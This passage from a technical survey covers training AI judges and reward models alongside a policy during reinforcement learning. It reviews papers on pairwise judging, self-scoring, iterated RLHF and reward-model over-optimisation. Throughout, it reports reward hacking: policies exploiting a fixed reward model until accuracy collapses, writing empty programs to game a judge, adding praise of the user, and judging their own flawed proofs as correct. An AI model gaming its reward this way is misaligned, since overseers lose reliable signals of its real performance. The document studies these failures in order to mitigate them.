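| Both in every update | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating did best at all three sizes, but it beat solving alone by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. Putting both objectives into every update, as Soft-SVeRL does, lowered the largest model's accuracy, so Soft-SVeRL might work better if it alternated.

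In all these runs, the reward for solving tasks came from the answer key, so the policy never trained on the judge's mistakes. The experiments show that labels from known answers can train a judge, but they don't test whether that judge would stay accurate if the policy learned from its verdicts.

### Judging in pairs, and two ways it collapses

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to compare its own programs in pairs. They chose pairs because models that score one program at a time often give too many programs the top score. In one example, the model gave 12 of 16 candidate programs 10 out of 10, although only 4 were correct.

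During training, the model reads two programs side by side and rates each from 1 to 10. The algorithm rescales the ratings to scores $v_A$ and $v_B$ between 0 and 1. Test suites supply the labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, each 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. The judging reward is

$$r_{\text{judge}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\,\big]\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big).$$

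The part in square brackets is a cutoff. A score earns nothing unless it lies within 0.2 of the truth.

#### The middle-score judge

Without the cutoff, a score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 whether the program works or not. A model that can't yet tell working programs from broken ones would get the same average reward by guessing, but with more variation, so the reward doesn't favor definite scores over 0.5. Singh and colleagues call the result the "Safe Bet Collapse": the judge gives every program a middling score, which carries no information. The table shows the rewards for a pair with one working program and one broken one.

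| Score for working program | Score for broken program | Reward without cutoff | Reward with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the cutoff, a middling score gets no reward, and even a blind guess of 0 or 1 does better. But the scores no longer work as probabilities, because a model that is 60% sure a program works gets the most reward by giving it a 1.

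#### The empty-answer loop

The other failure starts with pairs in which both programs are wrong. An empty program is the easiest to reject, so the judging reward is highest when the policy writes nothing. Singh and colleagues warn that the policy can then start writing empty or trivially wrong programs, which they call the "Empty Solution Loop". The solving reward does little to prevent this on hard problems, because it gives a serious but failed attempt the same zero as an empty program.

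Their rule is to train the judge only on pairs with at least one working program. If the policy writes only blank programs, no pairs qualify and the judge gets no reward.

This rule also increases the judge's reward for approving everything, which matters for always-yes collapse. Every pair now has one or two working programs, so at least half of the programs the judge sees work. A judge that gives everything full marks earns 0.5 on a mixed pair but 1.0 on a pair of working programs, and pairs of working programs become more common as the policy improves. A judge that can tell the programs apart still earns more on mixed pairs. But using only mixed pairs would have blocked the loop without increasing the reward for leniency.

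#### Results with fresh and stored examples

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems for 150 steps, with eight samples per problem. A baseline used all eight for solving, while V1 used four for solving and four for judging. V1 still had a higher first-try success rate, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests.

Each model was tested as a judge by choosing the best of 16 programs it had written. On the older LiveCodeBench version, V1's choices were correct 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time. Some of that difference probably comes from comparing pairs at test time, which also helps models without this training. GPT-OSS-20B gained 8.6 points on the same benchmark just by switching to pairs.

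In a further comparison directly relevant to fixed gold buffers, the researchers trained another model on judging examples that the original model had written before training began. The model that judged its own current programs did better on all three benchmarks. The test measures solving and judging together, so a better judge may not explain the whole gain, but the result does favour fresh examples over stored ones.

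V1 also avoids a problem with GRPO, which teaches a judge nothing from an example when all the sampled verdicts are wrong. V1 judges each pair once and compares the reward with the average over other pairs, so a wrong verdict can get a negative advantage even if the model would repeat it every time.

### Reading a score from the last token

Written verdicts are expensive, because the model has to produce a second piece of text for every solution it judges. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, reduce this to a single extra token, or word-piece. When the model finishes a solution, it can compute a probability for every token that might come next. The researchers pick a reserved token $z_c$ that the model otherwise never uses, and turn its probability into a score:

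$$r_s=\beta_v\big(\log\pi_\theta(z_c|x,y)-c_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's average log-probability under the original model, which is −23 for Qwen2.5-7B, and $\beta_v$ is 0.1. The score is 0 if the token's probability stays at $e^{-23}$, about one in ten billion, and 1 if it rises to $e^{-13}$, about two in a million. A score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct". Even at a score of 1, the token is far too unlikely to appear in the text, so learning to judge hardly disturbs the solutions.

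The score follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also underlies DPO. Applied to verdicts, the formula says that the reward for choosing $z_c$ equals

$$\beta_v\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_c|x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_c|x,y)}+\beta_v\log Z(x,y).$$

$Z$ is usually impossible to compute, but here its logarithm is practically zero. The original model gives $z_c$ a probability of about $10^{-10}$, and the reward multiplies this by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so $Z$ differs from 1 by only a few millionths.

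Training adds the squared error $(r_s-c)^2$ to the usual loss, weighted so that correct and wrong solutions have equal total influence. This is ordinary regression on the answer key's labels, so it corrects the score even when the model is confidently wrong.

Yang and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well each model judged its own mathematics solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

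| Judging F1 | Before training | Solving practice only | LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 15.7 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 43.3 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

An F1 of 79.6 means that the gap $t-f$ is at least 0.59, because a harmonic mean never exceeds an ordinary average. The improvement is large, but somewhat less clear than it looks in the table, because the first two columns come from written verdicts, the last comes from the trained score, and each model judged a different set of solutions. A comparison on the same solutions is more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B's self-score nearly matched the 80.0 reached by a dedicated reward model with 72 billion parameters.

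After 200 steps of training the score alone, the researchers let the self-score influence the policy, giving it 10% of the weight in the advantage and the answer key the other 90%. Average solving accuracy rose from 41.1% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and by less than half a point for the other two models. The F1 scores were about the same with or without the self-score in the advantage, so the judge showed no sign of damage, though a policy has little to gain from exploiting a score with so little weight.

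Outside mathematics, the method worked less well. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general reasoning questions, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check whether answers matched the key. The self-score reached an F1 of only 65 to 70, and mixing it into the reward made the policy worse, so they left it out. Those F1 values still imply a gap of at least 0.30, and Soft-SVeRL successfully trained a policy with an estimated gap of 0.14. The self-score was therefore probably good enough to learn from on its own, but worse than the signal it was replacing. The researchers suspect that the model's weaker general reasoning and the small checker's noisy labels both limited the judge's accuracy.

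### A separate verifier that grades each step

*RL Tango* gives the judge, called the verifier, its own weights, so policy updates cannot change it. The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier starts from Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. For each solution, the verifier comments on every step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with an overall verdict.

The answer key labels only the overall verdict, and the verifier is rewarded for getting that verdict right and for following the format. The policy, however, learns from the verifier's marks on individual steps, which no label checks. In a solution with $K$ steps, each approved step adds $1/K$ to the policy's reward and each rejected step subtracts $1/K$. *RL Tango* relies on the expectation that a verifier can't keep getting the overall verdict right without also getting better at judging the steps.

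The method limits the damage if this fails. The verifier trains for 40 steps before it starts guiding the policy, and then gets one update for every three policy updates. With GRPO, step marks carry 10% of the weight in the policy's advantage at first, and the answer key carries the rest. The step marks' share falls to 0.1% by the end to reduce reward hacking.

After 200 updates, the policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on the answer key alone. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which annotators marked the errors, the verifier scored an F1 of 43.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6, but the verifier started from a different but related model, so the difference only roughly measures what training added.

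A small experiment isolates the effect of updating the verifier. It used two 1.5-billion-parameter models, a policy and a verifier, on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can also check every step. Training both models produced the best policy, and the verifier improved at marking steps and at giving overall verdicts. With the verifier frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and ended up below a policy trained only on exact rewards. This suggests that a poor judge can do harm even when an answer key supplies most of the reward, but it is weak evidence about freezing a good verifier, because the frozen one was inaccurate from the start.

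### Does the skill carry over to tasks without answers?

An answer key already scores solutions better than any of these judges. For training a policy, the judge is most valuable on tasks that have no key, such as writing essays or giving advice. It isn't obvious that training the judge on mathematics would make it better at scoring those tasks.

Some parts of the skill look general. A judge trained on many cases where its own tidy, confident solutions were wrong may give essays less credit for being tidy and confident. Spotting a contradiction is much the same task in a proof and in a report. But if the judge mainly learned to solve the problem again and compare results, that method won't work on a short story, which has no correct answer to compare against.

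*URPO* offers the most relevant measurements. It trains a model on a mixture of labelled rankings, checkable problems and instructions for which the model scores its own responses. Lu and colleagues held back the self-scored instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model could learn to judge before it trained on its own scores. They also left out parts of the mixture and tested the resulting judges on RewardBench, much of which is ordinary conversation.

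| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.64 | 46.60 | 65.81 | 50.84 | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored instructions | 76.40 | 48.90 | 61.35 | 62.91 | 62.39 |
| Rankings only (the separate reward model) | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 | 83.55 |
| Rankings and self-scored instructions | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 | 84.70 |
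| Rankings and checkable problems | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 | 85.15 |

Without labelled rankings, the model remained a poor judge. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model can't learn to judge reliably from its own verdicts. The result is weaker evidence about transfer, because *URPO* used the answer keys only to reward solving, so the model never practised judging whether a solution was correct.

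Lu and colleagues also argue that reasoning skill carries over to judging, since adding checkable problems to the rankings raised the mean from 83.55 to 85.15. The breakdown by category doesn't support this very well. The gain came mostly from hard chat, with a little from safety, while the score for judging reasoning fell by two points. Adding self-scored instructions instead of checkable problems produced most of the same gain.

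The highest score, 85.15, also came from a run with no self-scored instructions. The run with the best AlpacaEval score used all three kinds of data, but the RewardBench comparison omits it. The comparison therefore has no judging score for the policy that performed best after training on its own judgments.

Chen and colleagues trained models to judge their own solutions, and this transferred to judging another model's solutions, but all the solutions were in mathematics. None of these experiments trained a judge on answer-key labels and then tested it on writing or advice.

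Developers can also reduce their dependence on transfer by making more of a task checkable. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) does this for web pages. A critic reads the source code, without running it, and predicts which of the user's requirements the page meets. Browser tests then label each requirement as met or unmet. Training rewards the critic first for correct predictions, and only later for advice that leads to a better page. The tests cover functions such as whether a button works, but not how good the page looks.

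When a task has no checkable answer, another model's judgment usually replaces the answer key. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares several rewards of this kind for a critic. In one, a judge compares the revised answer with the original, and the reward is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are equal and 0 if it is worse. A critic trained this way can learn the judge's mistakes.

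### What Moonshot and DeepSeek claim, and what they measured

Moonshot kept updating Kimi K2's critic on checkable problems because its developers expected the critic's skill at judging them to transfer to open-ended answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the critic was first trained on a mix of public and in-house preference data. Some of its criteria for open-ended answers were meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

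The report states that the updates let the critic recalibrate as the policy changes, and it credits the process with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. The account of the method doesn't support these causal claims with measurements of the critic's accuracy on open-ended answers or a comparison with a run without the updates. Kimi K2's overall benchmark results can't support them either, because many other parts of the training could have produced those results.

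Moonshot's next report, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), extends the approach to agents that write code, search, or produce documents and other artifacts. Language-model judges now score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, and these scores supplement exact rewards where those exist. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria to make the judges harder to exploit. The report no longer mentions refining the critic on checkable prompts, and it again gives no figures for the judges' accuracy.

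DeepSeek did publish RewardBench scores for an earlier model as a judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a score of 87.0, about level with the best version of GPT-4o at the time, and 89.6 when the model took six votes. DeepSeek then used the model's votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Like *URPO*'s score on the same benchmark, these scores don't show how well the model judged its own answers as training changed them.

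According to the newer *DeepSeek-V4* report, using the policy as its own judge brings the model's reasoning into its evaluations and produces "highly robust scoring". The report also claims that little human annotation is needed because the model can generalise from its own logic. Its description of the judge includes no accuracy figures from before or after reinforcement learning, and no comparison with a frozen or separate judge.

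Either laboratory could test its claim with human-ranked stories and essays. It would train two critics alongside the same kind of policy, update only one on checkable problems, and have people rank new samples of the policy's writing at intervals. If the skill transfers, the updated critic should keep agreeing with those rankings for longer than the other critic.

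## Retraining a separate reward model as the policy changes

Policy training can't change a reward model that has its own weights. But the policy's answers still change, so the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and the reward model can become less accurate on the new answers. The usual remedy is to label some of these answers and retrain the reward model.

A fixed judge can work well on one kind of answer and fail on another. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that compares each answer with a reference. Training on competition problems, where most answers are numbers, raised the policy's average benchmark score from 13.3% to 29.9%, almost as high as training with a much stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Training on problems whose answers are equations, matrices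 and similar objects lowered the score from 13.3% to 9.5% with the small verifier, but raised it to 31.8% with the strong one. The small verifier had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of disputed answers of this kind, a rate that was evidently too low for training.

### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation happens when a policy trains too long against an imperfect reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the reward model's score almost always keeps rising, but true quality improves only at first and then often declines.

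Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the shape of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each proxy.

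They measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. The score returns to zero at $e\,d^*$, so a policy that moves about 2.7 times the optimal distance ends up no better than it began. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

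Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different errors. Some of the proxy's high scores are noise, so selecting for high scores wastes part of the optimisation from the start and lowers $\alpha$. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Retraining on new answers should mainly reduce this second error.

More labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. The researchers found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. A KL penalty, much like stopping early, limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this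 result may depend on their settings.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as a proxy for true quality.

#### What the curve predicts for retraining

Gao and colleagues extended the formula to a policy that covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, so the total is

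$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

For example, with $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$ and $d=20$, a single round goes well past its peak and ends with a gain of only 0.1. Two rounds give a gain of 13.9, and four give 27.8.

The prediction must fail at some retraining frequency, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because it implies that more frequent retraining always brings larger gains. It also assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first one was around the initial policy. That accuracy is harder to achieve if the policy's remaining mistakes are more subtle.

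### One round of retraining

Iterated RLHF repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or whatever stands in for them, pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the new labels, with or without the labels from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, either from its latest weights or from an earlier checkpoint.

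The labels in step 2 correct the judge. If some of the policy's answers exploit the old reward model, those answers get unfavorable labels, and the new reward model learns to score them lower. The correction comes late, because an exploit can appear in the sample only after the policy has started using it.

Retraining on new comparisons may also fail to correct the reward model. Suppose the policy has learned to end every answer by praising the user's question. Both answers in each new pair then contain the praise, so comparing them can't show that it is worthless. Earlier pairs in which only one answer contained the praise would show this, which is one argument for keeping old labels.

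### What to keep and where to restart

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the main ways of running this loop. As in the earlier OpenAI experiments, a larger reward model simulated the human labeller. It had 7 billion parameters, compared with 410 million for the policy and 70 million for most of the trained reward models. In each of four rounds, the simulated labeller compared new answers for each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers fitted a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

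#### Pooling the labels

The researchers tried training the reward model on the latest round's labels, on all labels so far, and on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. For this comparison, the policy restarted each time from its original checkpoint, and only the newest reward model set the reward.

All three approaches did much better in round four than in round one. The first round's policy collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200, and its gold score became negative. The later policies kept positive scores even at that divergence. Since the latest-labels version had the same amount of data in round four as in round one, newer answers must have helped even without more data.

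Keeping every label worked best, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A fixed-size sample of old and new labels did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so the advantage seems to come more from the amount of data than from including labels from earlier rounds.

The small amount of data may partly explain this. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to learn much, and Wolf and colleagues collected labels for only 1,000 instructions per round. The two studies used different models and data, so the threshold may not apply to both, but pooling could matter less for a developer with 100,000 new labels per round.

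#### Combining reward models

By round four there are four reward models, and a developer could use the older ones along with the newest. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest model alone, and neither matched pooling the labels.

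That is not very surprising, because the older reward models no longer suit the current policy, yet they make up three quarters of an equally weighted average in round four. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from pooled labels by the fourth round. Both methods require running every reward model on every answer.

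#### Choosing the policy's starting point

In these experiments, restarting the policy from its original checkpoint was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy preserves the earlier training, along with any flaws it introduced. The continued policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, partly because its answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones.

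A compromise is to start from a point between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is 0 for a full restart and 1 for continuing without one. This approach improved steadily from round to round, but it did not catch up with a full restart and could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

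The extended formula, which describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, predicts large gains from retraining, but in these results the policy that continued did worst. The length of the rounds may explain the difference. Each ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty, long enough for the first policy to go far past its peak. A policy that stopped near its peak each time would carry less damage into the next round, and Wolf and colleagues also emphasise early stopping when the policy isn't restarted.

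#### How much the loop fixes

Gains had nearly levelled off after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some over-optimisation after four. The researchers also compared the full distributions of scores from the trained reward model and the simulated labeller, because an average can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions became more similar at first, then diverged as the policy changed further.

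The policy and reward models were tiny by current standards, and a simulated labeller is more consistent than people are, so it would be risky to rely on this experiment for the number of useful rounds. The ranking of the options probably generalises better, at least to developers who have few labels and train for long rounds.

### Matching the judge to the policy before training

Developers can also collect labels on the policy's own answers just once, before policy training begins. Aggarwal and colleagues do this in their RLLM method. Their judge is a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. They train it on answers sampled from the policy and labelled by a stronger model or a verifier, then use it to provide the reward while the policy trains.

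They report that this judge produced better policies than judges trained on other models' answers, and better policies than prompted models without such training, including GPT-OSS-120B. The result supports matching a judge's training data to the policy, but it doesn't show how often to repeat the process, because the judge stays fixed once policy training starts.

The researchers also found that the judge has to be clearly more capable than the policy. In one set of experiments, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. A judge that much stronger may stay accurate for longer without retraining, but a laboratory's best model has no stronger model to judge it, so RLLM may be less suitable for training it.

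### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shortens the round to a single training step. The policy writes 16 solutions to each math problem, a reward model given the reference answer scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. The same step then updates the reward model on a pair of solutions, one correct and one incorrect.

The correct solution comes from the policy. A rule-based program, Math-Verify, compares the final answers of the policy's solutions with the reference answer, and the algorithm randomly picks one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepts. Another language model creates the incorrect solution by rewriting the correct one to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the answer is wrong.

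The researchers had good reason not to use the solutions that the program rejected, because treating them as negative examples would have taught the reward model many false labels. On a test set, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but 28% of its rejections (204 solutions) were correct solutions whose answers it couldn't read.

The table shows the average over five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. For the fixed reward model with Qwen, the paper reports an average of 38.9, but the five individual scores average 29.2.

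| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based program | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Two runs began with the same reward model, but one kept it fixed while the other updated it during training. With the fixed model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 after about 120 steps, just as accuracy on MATH500 collapsed. With updates, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

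The reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled solutions, stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that updating did not destabilise it. However, accuracy on a fixed probe set can't show whether the policy is exploiting the reward model. The fixed reward model scored a constant 89.4% on VerifyBench, yet the policy exploited it completely.

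It is a little surprising that Cooper works, since none of its negative examples are mistakes the policy made. It may work because the two solutions in a pair are nearly identical in style, so the reward model can separate them only by whether the answer is right. Training the reward model on enough such pairs would make it hard for the policy to raise its reward through style alone.

Cooper has little practical advantage on tasks where a program can check answers, because using the program alone produced policies within 0.5 points of Cooper's. In its present form, Cooper also can't be used on other tasks, because it needs the program to assign positive labels and check negative ones.

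### Grading proofs when the errors get harder to find

A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a judge that could find flaws in the proof itself. They retrained the judge over several rounds as the proofs improved.

Mathematicians produced the first labels by scoring model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. The verifier lists a proof's problems, then gives it a score $s'$. If the output follows the format, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the experts' score.

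A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that don't exist, much as the judges described earlier chose the right answer for the wrong reason. The experts therefore graded the verifier's written analyses too, and the researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making the proof scores less accurate.

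#### Labels from repeated checking

As the proofs improved, experts took longer to find their flaws, so Shao and colleagues automated the work. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the problem is real, and the majority result decides. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a valid objection, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

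This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say their checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

The verifier is to some extent learning from its own labels here, which worked poorly for the image judge in Chen and Pan's experiment, but here a few confirmed objections can overrule a large majority of approvals. Suppose the verifier finds a particular flaw in only 10% of its analyses. A majority vote would approve the proof nearly every time. With 16 independent analyses, there is an 81% chance that at least one finds the flaw, and the meta-verifier then only has to confirm it. These labels can therefore be more accurate than the verifier's typical verdict, and training on them can improve the verifier. If the verifier never finds a proof's flaw, however, the proof still goes into the training data with a perfect score.

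#### How separate the judge is

The policy and the verifier have separate weights while the policy trains, but each round's policy starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier, and the next verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines both models' skills. Behaviors that the policy learns in one round can therefore carry over to the next round's verifier.

The researchers also wanted the policy to judge its own proofs. At first it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the accuracy and soundness of the policy's self-assessment. The verifier graded both, so the policy earned more by admitting a mistake than by hiding it.

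The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the high scores do not come from a lenient verifier. When the system failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify the real flaws in its own proof, which is good evidence that judging and proving improved together. However, the published experiments do not include a run with a verifier trained only once, so they do not measure the effect of retraining.

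### Critics that write feedback

Some critics that train alongside the policy write advice for it instead of setting its reward. They provide evidence about staleness, because advice that suited an early policy may not suit a later one. They provide less evidence about exploitation, because the policy's reward comes from elsewhere.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train such a critic for agents that shop online, carry out household tasks, run simulated experiments and search for information. In their method, ECHO, the policy makes an attempt and the environment scores it. The critic then writes eight different pieces of advice, and the policy tries again with each. If the score goes from $s_o$ to $s_r$, the critic earns

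$$\ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}.$$

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns it 0.29, so training keeps rewarding the critic for finding small faults in good attempts. GRPO updates the critic and the policy together. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
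| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld (experiments) | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| DeepSearch (search) | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

Freezing the critic lowered the score in all four environments, and in two of them the score was lower than with no critic at all. A natural explanation is that the frozen critic became outdated as the policy changed. To check whether the policy's mistakes changed, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure early, midway and late in training, then mapped the descriptions by similarity. The most common kinds of failure shifted in every environment, although they overlapped more in the household and science tasks.

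But the frozen critic appears never to have been trained, so it may have done worse partly because it lacked skill. The WebShop training curves are the best evidence for staleness, because the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later. A critic trained for half the run and then frozen would be a better control.

#### Advice on writing

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trains a critic for creative writing and research reports. The policy and the critic are both Qwen3-8B models. GPT-OSS-120B provides the labels. It reads the original text, the advice and the revision, and scores whether the advice identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether the text improved in that respect. DPO then trains the policy to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts.

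In the updated version, the critic and policy took turns training for three rounds, while in the comparison each trained once on the same total amount of data. The policy's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72 with three rounds and to 75.96 with one. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the three-round policy's text on 36 and the one-round policy's text on 5. Another 8 were ties, and one had no majority.

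The human preference is stronger than the 0.76-point difference suggests, but it doesn't necessarily come from updating the critic. Over three rounds, the policy also learned from revisions of its more recent drafts, which could help with any critic. The experiment didn't include a control policy trained for three rounds with the first round's critic. A different experiment supports matching the critic to the policy. Critics trained to advise a 3-billion- or 4-billion-parameter model brought the same Qwen3-8B policy to only 74.62 and 75.08.

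GPT-OSS-120B never changes, so the critic or the policy could still learn to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best candidate in 89.5% of sampled cases, which suggests that most of the scores do not depend on one model's quirks. The human comparison is also reassuring, because the scores are supposed to represent human readers.

#### Updating the criteria instead of the weights

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system that improves an agent by editing the software around it, such as its instructions, tools and memory, without changing any model's weights. A list of criteria for good behaviour guides the edits, and the system revises it every round. It looks for patterns in the latest failures and turns them into new criteria. A judge then checks each recorded attempt against every criterion, without being told whether the attempt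 succeeded. Criteria that separate failures from successes move up the list.

RuHarness uses task success to determine which criteria matter, so its outside labels come from the benchmark's own tests. It accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on a separate set of tasks by more than 0.05. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, RuHarness averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks, compared with 44.2% for the unmodified agent and 49.2% for the best competing method. The competing methods differ from RuHarness in more than their criteria, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of revising the criteria.

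### Costs and risks

#### New labels in every round

Retraining needs new labels each time, and the labels get harder to produce as the policy improves. Keeping the old labels doesn't add to the labeling work, but it makes the reward model slower to train. If each round trains on all the labels collected so far, four rounds process ten rounds' worth of labels, because the first round's labels are used four times, the second round's three times, and so on. Choosing carefully which answers to label can reduce the number of labels needed.

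Retraining also can't fix errors in the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and mention a robotic hand that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. A reward model that learns perfectly from such labels will reward the appearance, and new labels from the same people will repeat the error. Simulated experiments leave out this risk because the simulated labeller is right by definition.

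#### Forgetting earlier failures

A reward model trained only on recent answers may lose the ability to recognize flaws in older ones, so an old trick might earn high reward again if the policy returns to it. This risk should be greatest when the policy restarts from its original checkpoint, because it then produces its early kinds of answer again. Yet in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, which restarted the policy in this way, using only the latest labels still gave large improvements, so forgetting was not a serious problem there, at least over four rounds.

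Longer loops may need more protection. *CineEvolve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model to plan films and criticise the results. After each round, it keeps a random half of the critic's training examples and replaces the rest with Gemini 3.1 Pro's criticism of the newest plans. The training set stays the same size, but only an eighth of the original examples are left after three replacements. RuHarness avoids this kind of loss by moving a criterion to a dormant list when the failure it checks for disappears, and reactivating it if the failure comes back. This is easy with written criteria but much harder with what a reward model has stored in its weights.

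#### A shifting reward scale

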